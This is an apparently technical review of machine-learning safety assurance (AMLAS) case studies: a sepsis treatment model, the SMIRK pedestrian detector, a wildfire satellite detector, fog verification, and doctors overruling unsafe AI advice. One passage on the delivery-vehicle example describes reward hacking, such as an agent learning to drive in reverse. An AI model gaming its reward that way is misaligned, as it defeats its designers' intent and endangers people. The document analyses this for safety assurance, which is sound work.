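The way the model describes patients may also limit the effect of a penalty. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the AI Clinician assigns each patient to one of 750 states every four hours. Patients in the same state get the same recommendation. If a state includes people with blood pressures above and below 55, the model can't follow a rule that applies to only some of them. This could help explain why the retrained model made only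 about 6% fewer unsafe choices than the original.

The two sepsis teams had different amounts of data on the behaviour they wanted to prevent. A penalty in the reward affects training only if the penalised decisions appear in the records. Doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions by Festor and colleagues' definitions, so the algorithm had plenty of examples. The sudden vasopressor jumps that Jia and colleagues wanted to prevent were much rarer. They therefore had good reason to penalise the model's own recommendations instead, even if their formula has problems.

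Later research has moved away from fixed penalties. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) tested a hand-written penalty for high doses and criticised it for treating 2,000 mL and 3,000 mL of fluid alike and for ignoring how much each patient can tolerate. The AI Clinician's fixed 30-point penalty has the same weakness.

One alternative is a cost that rises gradually. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formula for high blood pressure in one group of patients:

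cost = min(2, max(0, (mean arterial pressure − 85) / 10))

The cost is 0.9 at a pressure of 94 and 1.1 at 96, so a small difference between patients no longer causes a large difference in cost. The benchmark also keeps safety costs separate from the reward, so developers can limit them without deciding how many points of survival each one is worth. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) combines both approaches by penalizing vasopressor use in the reward and limiting blood lactate separately.

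None of these penalties deals with doses that doctors rarely tried. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) adds a guard that keeps the policy within situations well represented in the records. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a benchmark built from hospital data, cites the York work and warns that policies based only on a patient's current state may still change doses suddenly.

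### How well AMLAS fits reinforcement learning

Hawkins and colleagues expected the AMLAS work on safety requirements to help with reinforcement learning too, and the sepsis studies support this. How well the other AMLAS activities transfer to reinforcement learning depends on whether the model learns from old records or by acting in a simulator.

| AMLAS activity | Learning from patient records | Learning in a simulator |
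|---|---|---|
| Derive safety requirements | Transfers | Transfers |
| Create three separate data sets | Transfers | Training and test plans replace the data sets |
| Check that labels are correct | Does not transfer, because nobody knows the correct dose | Becomes a check that the simulator is realistic |
| Record design choices | Transfers, with the reward and penalties added | Transfers, with the reward and penalties added |
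| Test candidates before choosing one | Partly transfers: developers can count unsafe recommendations but only estimate survival | Transfers, using simulated trials |

Imrie and colleagues wrote AMLAS-RL, the version of AMLAS for reinforcement learning, mainly with simulators in mind. Stage 4 changes little, except that the development log has to include the reward function and any separate cost function. Candidates can have different reward functions, so developers can't compare them fairly by total reward and have to use the internal test plan, which measures behaviour against the safety requirements.

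In the delivery vehicle example, one network chooses the wheel speeds and another estimates the value of those choices. The developers planned 500 training missions of up to 500 timesteps each. This is twice the vehicle's energy allowance, and the extra time lets the agent explore more. At each step, its reward is:

reward = β × (reduction in distance to the goal) − cost

The cost is 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle, and β weights progress towards the goal. The published formula reverses the sign of the costs, which would reward collisions, but the text makes clear that the costs are penalties.

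This reward only loosely matches the safety requirements. The vehicle must not spend more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, but the penalty for the twenty-first is no larger than for the first, so an agent could earn a high reward while breaking the limit. A collision carries the same penalty as 100 timesteps in an unsafe zone, and Imrie and colleagues don't explain that ratio. They warn more generally about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. For example, their vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its goods.

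The reward also makes the boundary between stages 3 and 4 less clear. Developers design it in stage 4, but it influences which situations the agent explores and therefore what data it learns from, which stage 3 covers. Imrie and colleagues leave this problem for future work, along with a trial on a physical robot.

Yu and colleagues mention a small Quanser car, which was the subject of a 2024 safety case. The safety case's developers applied three AMLAS stages to an existing reinforcement learning component. Applying the stages after training can reveal a badly designed reward, but fixing it means retraining the agent.

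## Testing the model before release

In stage 5 of AMLAS, people who did not build the model test it on data its developers have never used. For SMIRK, engineers from Infotiv ran these tests, while another company, Semcon, led the model's development. The wildfire team also used images collected by outsiders. The AI Clinician team had no data set withheld from its developers. All three projects relied on testing, and none published a mathematical proof about its model.

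### Scoring a detection by overlap

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds, and testers have to decide whether the box is accurate enough to count as a detection. SMIRK's testers used intersection over union, the same measure that guided the choice of model. It divides the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box by the total area the two cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0.

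Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, an area of 4,000 pixels. The detector draws a box of the same width around only the head and chest, 45 pixels high. The shared area is 1,800 pixels. The smaller box lies inside the larger one, so the total area is still 4,000 pixels and the score is 1,800 divided by 4,000, or 0.45.

A detection that scores below SMIRK's threshold of 0.5 counts as a false positive, even if the detector found a real person and the car should brake. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers struggle with this and recommend training project teams on it. They use the term "ghost braking" only when the car brakes wrongly.

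Small bounding boxes fail the overlap test most easily. In images from SMIRK's camera, a child 1.2 m tall standing 80 m away is about 14 pixels high and perhaps 5 wide. A predicted box of exactly the right size, but two pixels too far to the left, has an intersection over union of only 0.43.

The team defines a miss as a pedestrian for whom the detector draws no box, but its published count of misses must also include pedestrians whose boxes fit badly. Correct detections and misses in the verification data add up to 202,712, which is exactly the number of images with a pedestrian, even though the detector also drew 534 badly fitting boxes in the pedestrian scenarios.

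### SMIRK's results on the hidden images

The verification set has 208,884 images, 97% of which show a pedestrian. The table compares the results of the detector alone with those of the detector and anomaly detector together.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
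| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, far below the 50 cm limit. The team measured speed later, with the whole system running.

SMIRK depends on its anomaly detector because its pedestrian detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives. Borg and colleagues conclude that the two detectors together meet every requirement, but their own results give reason to doubt this for the sequence limit and for some groups of pedestrians.

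The first row understates the share of pedestrians SMIRK found, because Borg and colleagues divided correct detections by all images within 80 m, including those with nobody in them. Even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96.3%. The pedestrian detector found 99.9% of actual pedestrians by itself and 98.0% when combined with the anomaly detector.

The false positive rate, by contrast, makes the detector look better than it was, because only a few images show the cubes and pyramids it was supposed to ignore. The results for men, women and children cover 207,884 images and 534 of the 990 false positives at all distances. That leaves 1,000 images and 456 false positives for the scenarios with shapes. By this calculation, the detector mistook a shape for a person in about 46% of the shape images. On the internal test data, which had spheres and cones, the figure was about 69%.

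A detector could meet the 0.1% limit and still be poor at recognising shapes. The limit allows 158 false positives in the 158,066 images within 80 m. Even if all 1,000 shape images were within that distance, a detector could get almost 16% of them wrong and still pass. False alarms per image without a pedestrian would have been a more useful measure for ghost braking.

Borg and colleagues say that pyramids and children caused roughly equal shares of the detector's 330 false positives within 80 m. Their detailed results support this only for all distances combined. Children accounted for 512 false positives in total, but 507 were beyond 80 m. Within 80 m, nearly all the false positives were shapes.

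### Partly hidden pedestrians

The testers also reported results for 1,031 images of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view. The detector missed the pedestrian in 165 of them (16%), and adding the anomaly detector raised this to 226 (22%). Both rates are well above the 7% limit for pedestrians within 50 m.

The detector by itself also missed exactly 165 pedestrians within 50 m. These are probably the same 165, which would mean it reliably found everyone nearby who was fully in view.

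Borg and colleagues recorded partly hidden pedestrians as a known weakness and still counted the robustness requirements as met. This is partly justified because a person walking into view is usually fully visible a few frames later. But one of those requirements is that the component perform as required in every situation in its operating domain, which includes people entering the camera's view.

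### What the anomaly detector cost

The anomaly detector rejected every shape, which cut false positives within 80 m from 330 to 23. It also rejected 2,762 pedestrians whom the detector had correctly found, all of them within 50 m. Misses in that range rose from 165 to 2,927. (One of the published tables gives 2,972, but that is the total for 80 m.)

These losses were very uneven. The next table shows misses at all distances for the three figures in the verification data.

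| Figure | Detector alone | With anomaly detector | Added misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Business woman | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

Borg and colleagues label the first row "males", but the construction worker is the only man in the verification data, so the problem probably has little to do with gender. On the internal test data, where the only man wore business casual clothes, the anomaly detector raised misses among men from 99 to only 109.

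The increase appears to push the miss rate for the construction worker within 50 m over the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues do not report this rate separately, but all three figures followed the same scripts, and the child's scenarios produced 30,731 images in that range. If the worker's scenarios produced about as many, the added misses alone are roughly 8% of the images. SMIRK must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, so a low average across the three figures is not enough.

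Borg and colleagues did separately check children, whom they considered the most difficult group. The component missed 0.81% of children within 50 m. Most of the problems detecting children occurred beyond 80 m, where it missed 24% of them. That distance is outside the range of the requirements, whereas the worker's added misses were all within 50 m.

The worker's clothing is the most likely explanation, though this is an inference. The anomaly detector was trained on three figures in casual or business clothes, so a helmet or a high-visibility vest would be unlike its training data, while the business woman's clothes would not. The child may have caused fewer problems because the software stretches each detected figure to the proportions of an average pedestrian, which hides differences in size. Distance may matter because a faraway figure has too little detail to look unusual. Putting the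 worker's clothes on one of the training figures would be a simple way to test the clothing explanation.

In the internal tests, the anomaly detector rejected only 21 of 134,948 correctly detected pedestrians. The problem appeared only when independent testers used pedestrian figures that the developers had held back, which is a good argument for AMLAS's use of separate verification data. The natural next step was to return to stage 3 and add more kinds of clothing, but the team accepted the result because the average was within the limit.

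### Was the trade worth it?

On the verification images, the anomaly detector caused about nine pedestrians to be missed for each false positive it removed within 80 m. The ratio is this high partly because the data contain about 200 images of pedestrians for every image of a shape. It also weights both errors equally, although ghost braking from a false positive is harder for a driver to correct than a missed pedestrian.

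SMIRK's anomaly detector is meant to reject objects that aren't people, but it also makes SMIRK miss more pedestrians. Whether this tradeoff makes sense on a road depends on how often the radar picks up something other than a person, and the team set no figure for this. If SMIRK's operating domain is taken literally, it includes only pedestrians, so the detector would have nothing useful to reject and would only increase the number of people SMIRK misses.

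SMIRK turns off its anomaly detector for objects less than 10 m away because the detector could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images. They compared cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30 m, and the higher ones gave more accurate results but left more objects unchecked. At 70 km/h a car covers 10 m in about half a second, so the lack of checks within that distance matters little if SMIRK has already had time to react.

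The other, more worrying decision is that once the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, whatever later images show. Borg and colleagues justify this on the grounds that each scenario contains only one object. But if the detector wrongly rejects a construction worker in a single frame, SMIRK will not brake for that person. A miss rate per image could therefore understate the share of workers for whom the car fails to brake.

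### A limit of 1% or 3%?

SMIRK's requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of five-image sequences, but in their results Borg and colleagues compare the measured rate with a limit of 3%.

With the anomaly detector, SMIRK had repeated misses in 3,499 of 152,090 sequences (2.3%), which passes under only one of the two limits. Without the anomaly detector, the rate was 0.13%, and both versions were below 0.3% on the internal test data. Those results pass under either limit.

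The journal version of the paper contains the same two limits, with no explanation. Neither limit appears on the front page of the project's code repository, RISE's *SMIRK*. The repository includes a command for rerunning the detector's evaluation, so outsiders can check at least that part of the results. SMIRK fails the requirement as written, but the team may have relaxed the limit and forgotten to update the requirement, or 3% may be a misprint.

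The 2.3% figure also shows that the misses cluster, because only about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more if the component's misses within 80 m were random. Repeated misses are more dangerous than isolated ones because the car has less time left when it detects the person.

### Wildfire results, requirement by requirement

Hawkins and colleagues judged each unlabelled verification image by eye, as a pass or a fail.

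| ML safety requirement | Internal test | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Mark no point 6 pixels or more outside the real fire | Met | One image failed |
| Find 95% of fires | 99.2% found | No failures reported |
| At most 52 false alarms a month | None found | Every urban image failed |
| Meet these targets across all listed conditions | Not assessed separately | Failed for urban land |

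The model produced many false detections in every image of Greater Tokyo. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that it is unsuitable for cities and that the safety case should list this as a limitation. Outside the cities, one image failed because the marked area did not line up with the real fire. The researchers could not explain the misalignment and were still investigating it when they published.

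Narrowing the safety claim is a legitimate response to a failed test, but urban land was one of the conditions the model was supposed to handle. Somebody also has to enforce the limitation. The ground station could discard alerts from built-up areas, for example, but a crude filter might also discard alerts about fires at the edge of a town, which are among the most dangerous to people.

The passes are weaker evidence than the failures. A single image full of false alarms is enough to show a problem, but it takes 59 fires in a row without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a model finds at least 95% of fires. The collectors chose five types of land, two sizes of fire and three levels of cloud, which makes 30 combinations with a fire. Testing one fire of each kind would not have been enough, even if the model had found them all.

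The internal test used 1,000 labelled tiles. The team calculated a miss rate of 0.8% by dividing eight misses by all 1,000 tiles, but a miss rate should count only the tiles with fires. If half of the tiles had fires, the rate would be 1.6%. It would exceed the 5% limit only if fewer than 160 tiles had fires, so the model may well have passed anyway.

The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The satellite splits each frame into more than 1,000 tiles, so the labelled test covered less ground than one frame. Covering Oregon's area of about 250,000 km² once would take more than 80 frames, even with the larger frames implied by 30 m pixels. The test produced no false alarms, but over so small an area that is little evidence that the system will raise no more than 52 in a month.

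### Unsafe decisions by doctors and by the AI Clinician

Festor and colleagues compared the doctors' decisions with the model's recommendations for the same patients. The table shows how many data points met the conditions of each hazardous scenario and how the original model performed.

| Scenario | Data points | Unsafe decisions by doctors | Original model compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
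| A. Low blood pressure left untreated | 29,089 | 15,630 | Fewer |
| B. Maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 | Fewer |
| C. No fluid despite low blood pressure and probable lack of fluid | 661 | 356 | No significant difference |
| D. Maximum fluid dose despite signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 | Fewer |

Across all 984,269 data points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions (2.2%) and the original model made 20,079 (2.0%). After retraining with the penalties, the model made 18,929 (1.9%), 12% fewer than the doctors.

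At most 158,028 data points met the conditions of a scenario. As a share of those, the rate of dangerous treatments was about 14% for doctors, 13% for the original model and 12% for the retrained one. The retrained model did modestly better on these counts, but it still recommended thousands of treatments that the team's experts had called unquestionably dangerous.

The doctors' decisions in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the stated total. Such a round difference looks more like a misprint than the result of some decisions fitting two scenarios. If 22,489 is correct, the retrained model's advantage over doctors grows from 12% to 16%.

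Festor and colleagues tested whether the differences could be due to chance with a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

z = (model's rate − doctors' rate) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

Here *p* is the average of the two rates and *N* is the number of data points that meet the scenario's conditions. A value of z beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. Scenario C had only 661 cases, so the rates would have to differ by more than 5 percentage points to be significant. The test could easily have missed a smaller difference, so its result doesn't show that the model and the doctors were equally safe.

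The formula also assumes that the data points are independent, but one patient contributes many of them, and a patient whose blood pressure stays low for a day can appear in scenario A several times. The uncertainty is therefore greater than the value calculated with the formula. A better analysis would group the data by patient and compare the doctors and the model case by case.

The larger weakness is that the comparison used the training data. The team had penalised the doctors' unsafe decisions in those same records. The retrained model's lower count shows that the penalties had some effect but is weak evidence of how the model would behave with new patients. Repeating the count on patients held back from training would come much closer to what AMLAS requires in stage 5.

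### Did safety reduce performance?

Festor and colleagues also estimated how well patients would do under each set of decisions. The doctors' decisions scored about 0, the original model 99.5 and the retrained model 90. They conclude that the safety penalties reduced performance only slightly. Some of the drop occurs because the retrained model's score includes the new penalties.

The scores are hard to believe. The scale probably gives 100 points for survival and −100 for death, so a score of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived. No choice of fluid and vasopressor doses is likely to achieve that in intensive-care patients with sepsis. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that estimating outcomes from other people's decisions is difficult, and they did not try to measure what happened to patients after safe and unsafe choices. The counts of unsafe recommendations are more trustworthy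 because they only require comparing each dose with a rule.

Retraining also made the model recommend low doses of vasopressor more often. This change is plausible and may have happened because the penalties discouraged leaving low blood pressure untreated.

### Why nobody proved SMIRK safe

AMLAS allows formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs, as well as testing. Borg and colleagues used only testing because they considered it much more mature than formal verification for networks like SMIRK's detector.

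Proofs about such networks are difficult partly because the networks are large and partly because a proof needs an exact description of what can vary. Small changes in pixel values can be described exactly, but no simple formula describes the change from a business suit to a construction worker's outfit. A test with one new figure exposed SMIRK's problem with the worker, which a proof about pixel values would probably have missed.

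Fog is easier to describe, and Paterson and colleagues use it to show how a proof could support their road-sign example. They want to show that the detector finds stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. They propose a tool called DeepCert, from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model haze by mixing every pixel with a single fog colour:

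new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × fog colour

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is one solid colour. At ε = 0.5, the contrast between any two pixels is half the original.

Testing is one of two ways DeepCert can look for the lowest level of haze at which a network makes a mistake. It tries a level halfway between 0 and 1, moves up if the network is right and down if it is wrong, and repeats this until the range is very small. This is fast, but it could miss a failure at 0.3 if the network passes at 0.5, because the search then tries only higher levels.

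Marabou, a formal verification program, searches for any haze level between 0 and a chosen limit at which the network scores a wrong label for an image at least as high as the right one. If it proves that no such level exists, the network labels that image correctly at every level up to the limit.

The published proofs are small in scale. The DeepCert researchers trained six networks to distinguish seven German speed limit signs in 32-by-32-pixel images. They ran the formal check with 30 images of one type of sign on the two smallest networks, which classified only 82% and 85% of clear images correctly. In all 30 cases, testing and proof gave the same haze limit.

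The experiments show why the choice of property matters. On one image of a sign, the second network tolerated small pixel changes three times as large as the first did, which is the usual measure of robustness. But the first network withstood more haze, up to ε = 0.623 compared with 0.525. A team that relied on the usual measure would have chosen the worse network for fog, at least for that sign.

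A high score for robustness to haze can also be misleading. Haze seemed to have almost no effect on how two larger networks classified one type of sign, but only because they gave that label even to a completely blank image.

### What the fog analysis would prove

Paterson and colleagues' road-sign example includes a purely illustrative graph in which the detector's score falls below the required level once the amount of fog, ε, exceeds 0.5. They argue that the robustness requirement is met if normal driving never involves more fog than that.

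With a real network, a successful proof would cover only the particular images checked, with one fog colour and one way of adding fog, and not a new photograph of the same sign or fog combined with rain or darkness. DeepCert's published proofs also concern the label a network gives to an image, whereas a road-sign detector must first find the sign and draw a box around it. For the boxes, Paterson and colleagues point to a separate method that checks whether small changes in an image can cause a missed detection.

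The proof would also depend on how well the formula matches real fog. The formula adds the same amount of haze everywhere, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which only 5% of a beam's light gets through. If contrast falls at the same rate, ε = 0.5 for a sign 80 m away corresponds to a visibility of about 350 m, which is fairly light fog. With a visibility of 100 m, ε for the same sign would be about 0.91. A detector reliable only up to ε = 0.5 could therefore fail in thick fog at the distance where the car is supposed to find the sign.

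A proof also would not show how the model compares with a human driver. That would require showing drivers the same foggy images and counting the signs they missed. Paterson and colleagues set this comparison as their objective but describe no such experiment.

A complete check may be more practical for the AI Clinician than for either road system, because its whole policy fits in a table with one recommendation for each of 750 patient states. A short program could check whether any row recommends the maximum vasopressor dose and which patients in the records fall into that state. If no row did, scenario B could not occur for any patient. Festor and colleagues do not report such a check. Finding no such row would not show that the remaining recommendations were good, but it would be a stronger result than a lower count of unsafe choices in the training data.

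## Putting the component into the working system

A detector that does well on stored images can still fail in a car, because the radar may alert it too late or the brakes may not have time to work. The SMIRK and wildfire teams therefore also tested their components in a simulated system. For the two medical systems, the evidence comes from a later simulation with doctors and from hospital use.

### From 2,754 combinations to 38 tests

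Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's system tests from a short list of parameters, each with a few possible values.

| Parameter | Tests with a pedestrian | Tests with another object |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Left, centre or right of the road | Left, centre or right of the road |
| Distance from the car | Under 25 m, 25–50 m or over 50 m | Under 25 m, 25–50 m or over 50 m |
| Appearance | 6 human figures | Sphere, cube, cone or pyramid |
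| Speed | 0, 1 or 3 m/s | 0, 1 or 3 m/s |
| Direction | 5 angles, from straight towards the car to straight away from it | Not varied |
| Speed of the car | Under 10, 10–15 or 15–20 m/s | Under 10, 10–15 or 15–20 m/s |
| Combinations | 2,430 | 324 |

Pairwise testing avoids running all 2,754 combinations. It requires only that every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car, occur together in at least one test. This should expose failures that occur only when two conditions combine, but it can miss those that require three, such as a child, a fast car and a long distance. A standard generator produced 25 pedestrian tests and 13 object tests. The team then chose exact distances and car speeds that would cause a collision unless SMIRK braked.

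Borg and colleagues say that these tests cover every pair, but 25 tests are too few, because six figures and five directions alone make 30 pairs. The published list contains 21 of those pairs, and only one person in it moves straight towards the car. In the object tests, no object stands still or starts on the road, although the parameters include both values. The team may have dropped combinations that could not end in a collision, such as a person standing beside the road. That would not explain why no test puts a stationary object in the car's lane, which is an obvious test for ghost braking.

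### Two collisions that counted as passes

SMIRK started emergency braking in all 25 pedestrian tests, with no recorded delay after the radar first gave a time to collision below four seconds. The car avoided the pedestrian in 23 of them. In one of the other two, a woman started 15 m from the car, which slowed from 11 m/s to 3.11 m/s before hitting her. In the other, a woman started 20 m away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) and hit her at 15.99 m/s.

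SMIRK passed both tests, but to pass it only had to start braking. Its system safety requirement likewise is to brake when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, with no mention of avoiding the collision. Such a requirement is defensible, because no brake can save everyone who appears just in front of a car. But 3.11 m/s and 15.99 m/s both count as passes, so a pass shows little about how much protection SMIRK gives.

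The short distance also doesn't fully explain the second collision, in which the brakes seem to have had almost no time to act. To slow from 11 to 3.11 m/s within 15 m, the car in the first collision must have braked at an average of at least 3.7 m/s². At that rate, the car in the second collision would have hit the runner at less than 12 m/s.

One possible explanation is that the radar raised the alarm late. The team measured SMIRK's delay from the moment of the alarm, so the delay could be zero even if the alarm was late. The testers recorded the time and distance of each alarm, but the paper reports only the differences between alarm and braking. A fault in the radar logic would be outside the ML component but inside the system that stage 6 is supposed to test. A better criterion would compare each collision speed with the lowest speed the car could have reached by braking as soon as the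 person was in its path.

Many of the other tests were fairly easy. In 12 of the 25, the car started at less than 6 m/s (22 km/h), although SMIRK is meant for speeds of up to 70 km/h. The published scenarios and results don't quite match. About half of the starting speeds fall outside the range listed for the test. In two tests, the pedestrian started less than 25 m from the car, but the smallest recorded distance between them was over 30 m.

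SMIRK never braked in the 13 object tests. The team repeated all 38 tests, randomly changing every number by up to 10%, and SMIRK passed these too. The component took a median of 22 milliseconds to process an image and never more than 51.6, which easily meets the requirement of 10 images a second.

Four of the pedestrian tests used the construction worker, whom the anomaly detector had often rejected during verification. SMIRK braked each time, but this is only weakly reassuring. If the detector rejected the worker in 8% of images and each test depended on a single image, there would still be about a 50% chance of passing all four tests and their four randomised versions.

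The simulator's radar may also have made the tests easier. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and every object had a simple spherical one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. They had found in earlier work that very similar tests can give quite different results in another simulator.

### SMIRK's error log and its anomaly detector

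SMIRK's erroneous behaviour log has three main entries: lower accuracy for partly hidden pedestrians, lower accuracy for distant children, and an anomaly detector that does not work at close range. The log omits the construction worker and the two collisions, although the designers of the rest of the car would probably want to know about them.

The developers turned the anomaly detector off for anything within 10 m because no threshold could separate people from the cylinder at that range, where their error scores overlapped. At closing speeds above 2.5 m/s, an object on a steady collision course triggers SMIRK's four-second rule before it comes within 10 m. The cut-off therefore matters mainly for people and objects that enter the car's path late. It doesn't help a person the detector has already rejected at 12 m, because SMIRK never reverses a rejection.

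The earlier switch from the whole camera image to the detected object may matter more, because it abandoned a version that had shown promise at detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog.

SMIRK's safety claim holds only in clear daylight, and after this change no published part of the system checks for those conditions. In the dark, the new version might classify a pedestrian as unfamiliar and cancel the braking, although Borg and colleagues do not report testing this. They expect future designs to combine detectors that check different parts of the image. One could check the whole scene and warn the driver when conditions are unsuitable, while another checks the object.

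### Wildfire alerts on a simulated satellite

In their hardware-in-the-loop tests, Hawkins and colleagues simulated satellite passes over Oregon with different numbers of fires. The component had to find the fires and send alerts with their size and location.

The researchers had planned to compare the alerts with fires that NASA's FIRMS service reported for the same place and date, but this proved unreliable because FIRMS and Landsat-8 had captured their images at quite different times. They judged the results by eye instead, using a display in which active fires appear bright blue. Duller patches were ambiguous, so the researchers counted the errors in three ways.

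| Approach | Missed fires | False alerts | False alerts as a share of 921 detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 2.9% |
| Critical | 7 | 96 | 10.4% |

Under the generous approach, a dull patch the model had not marked counted as free of fire, and a mark touching any part of a fire counted as a complete detection. Under the critical approach, even a very dark blue patch could count as a missed fire, and a small, isolated mark on a medium-blue patch could count as a false alert. The paper reports slightly lower shares of false alerts, 2.85% and 9.44%, apparently because its denominator is the 921 detections plus the false alerts.

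The system missed at most 0.76% of fires under all three approaches, well within the limit of 5%. The conclusion about false alerts is much less convincing. Hawkins and colleagues say that the system "marginally missed" its limit of 52 a month under the critical approach and met it under the other two. But the critical approach's count of 96 is almost twice the limit, and they describe the 921 detections as coming from one pass, not a month. Even at the moderate approach's count of 27, two such passes would exceed the monthly limit. This may have been an unusually busy pass, but the share of false alerts was still well above the roughly 1% that the team gives for FIRMS.

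The tests also provide no system-level evidence that the 200 m location requirement is met, which the comparison with FIRMS was meant to check. Comparing the model's marks with the underlying image shows whether they line up, but not whether the satellite has placed the image correctly on the map. If the satellite's estimate of where its camera was pointing were wrong, the marks and the fire in the image would both be misplaced on the map but still line up. One way to test for this would be to compare the mapped positions of known landmarks in the images with their true coordinates.

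Once the system is in orbit, the team plans to check its alerts on the ground against other sources of fire data, though not in real time, and to update the software if necessary. The images a satellite sends after its alerts would help to identify false alerts but not missed fires, because they would only show places where the satellite had already detected a fire. Adding a few randomly chosen frames from each pass would help to identify missed fires.

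### Would a doctor stop unsafe advice?

In their AMLAS study, Festor and colleagues counted the AI Clinician's unsafe recommendations but did not test whether doctors would reject them. They thought field testing should wait until they had validated the model further on past records. They also said doctors' decisions to follow or dismiss its advice still needed study.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. (York's summary of the experiment mentions 40.) Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, with a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor examined the patient and prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. A screen then showed a recommendation from an AI system, and the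 doctor could revise the doses or ask for a senior opinion. Finally, the doctor had to say whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation automatically.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a study in which the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so it did not test the AI Clinician's own output. Each doctor saw six recommendations, of which four were safe and two involved an extreme overdose or underdose. The first was always safe, to establish some trust. In a pilot, doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

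| Result | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor stopped the advice | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor stopped it or asked for a senior opinion | 92% | Not reported |
| Doctor asked for a senior opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

The study's abstract reports that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, but the two figures are not directly comparable because only the 92% includes doctors who just asked for a senior opinion. Counted the same way, the figure for safe recommendations would be between 36% and 65%. Doctors had also asked for a senior opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any recommendation, so some of these requests had little to do with the AI. The 83% is the better estimate of how often doctors recognised the danger themselves. At that rate, they would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

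After retraining, about 1.9% of the AI Clinician's recommendations fell into the four hazardous scenarios. If doctors stopped recommendations at the same rates as in the simulation, then out of every 1,000 they would stop about 16 of the 19 unsafe ones and let three through. They would also stop about 284 safe ones. Doctors might not find a system they overrule this often very useful, and they might start to pay less attention to it.

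Doctors could well stop fewer unsafe recommendations in real use. A third of the recommendations in the study were unsafe, but a doctor using the AI Clinician would see an unsafe one about once in 50 times and might be less alert. Doctors in the study also had to choose their own dose first and were then asked directly whether to stop the machine, a question nobody may ask on a busy ward. According to the paper, the unsafe doses were also extreme, so the study may overestimate how often doctors would stop less obvious mistakes.

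Doctors who stopped the advice could still be influenced by it. They changed their prescriptions in 46% of all trials. On average, they changed their vasopressor doses by 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, probably partly because the unsafe doses were further from what they had planned. A safety case based only on the number of rejected recommendations would leave out this effect.

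Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more often at the AI's explanations or at the patient's chart and monitor. The explanations included the measurements that had most influenced the recommendation and the recommendation's predicted effect on mortality. These results give little reason to count such explanations as a safeguard.

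Following a script, the nurse then tried up to three times to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it. Two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that colleagues can weaken a safeguard as well as strengthen it.

### A prostate cancer system in hospital use

Jia and colleagues studied the Paige Prostate Suite in an NHS hospital where pathologists were already using it. They applied SHARD, one of the hazard-finding methods that NHS Digital recommends, to each step from the biopsy to the final report. A team with clinical, machine learning and safety backgrounds then rated each hazard's probability and severity.

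| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancerous slide classified as harmless | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Harmless slide classified as suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Cancer detected, but the marked spot is harmless tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Cancer detected, but the tissue map shows only part of it | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Cancer detected, but the map also includes harmless tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
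| Cancer detected, but the map shows only harmless tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Cancer detected, but its grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Result arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

The severity ratings depend on how the hospital makes a diagnosis. Pathologists examine several samples from each patient, and each sample appears on two slides, so another slide may show a cancer that the software missed on one. But the hospital's summary reports the highest Gleason score from any sample, so too high a grade on one slide could raise the patient's overall score if the pathologist accepted it.

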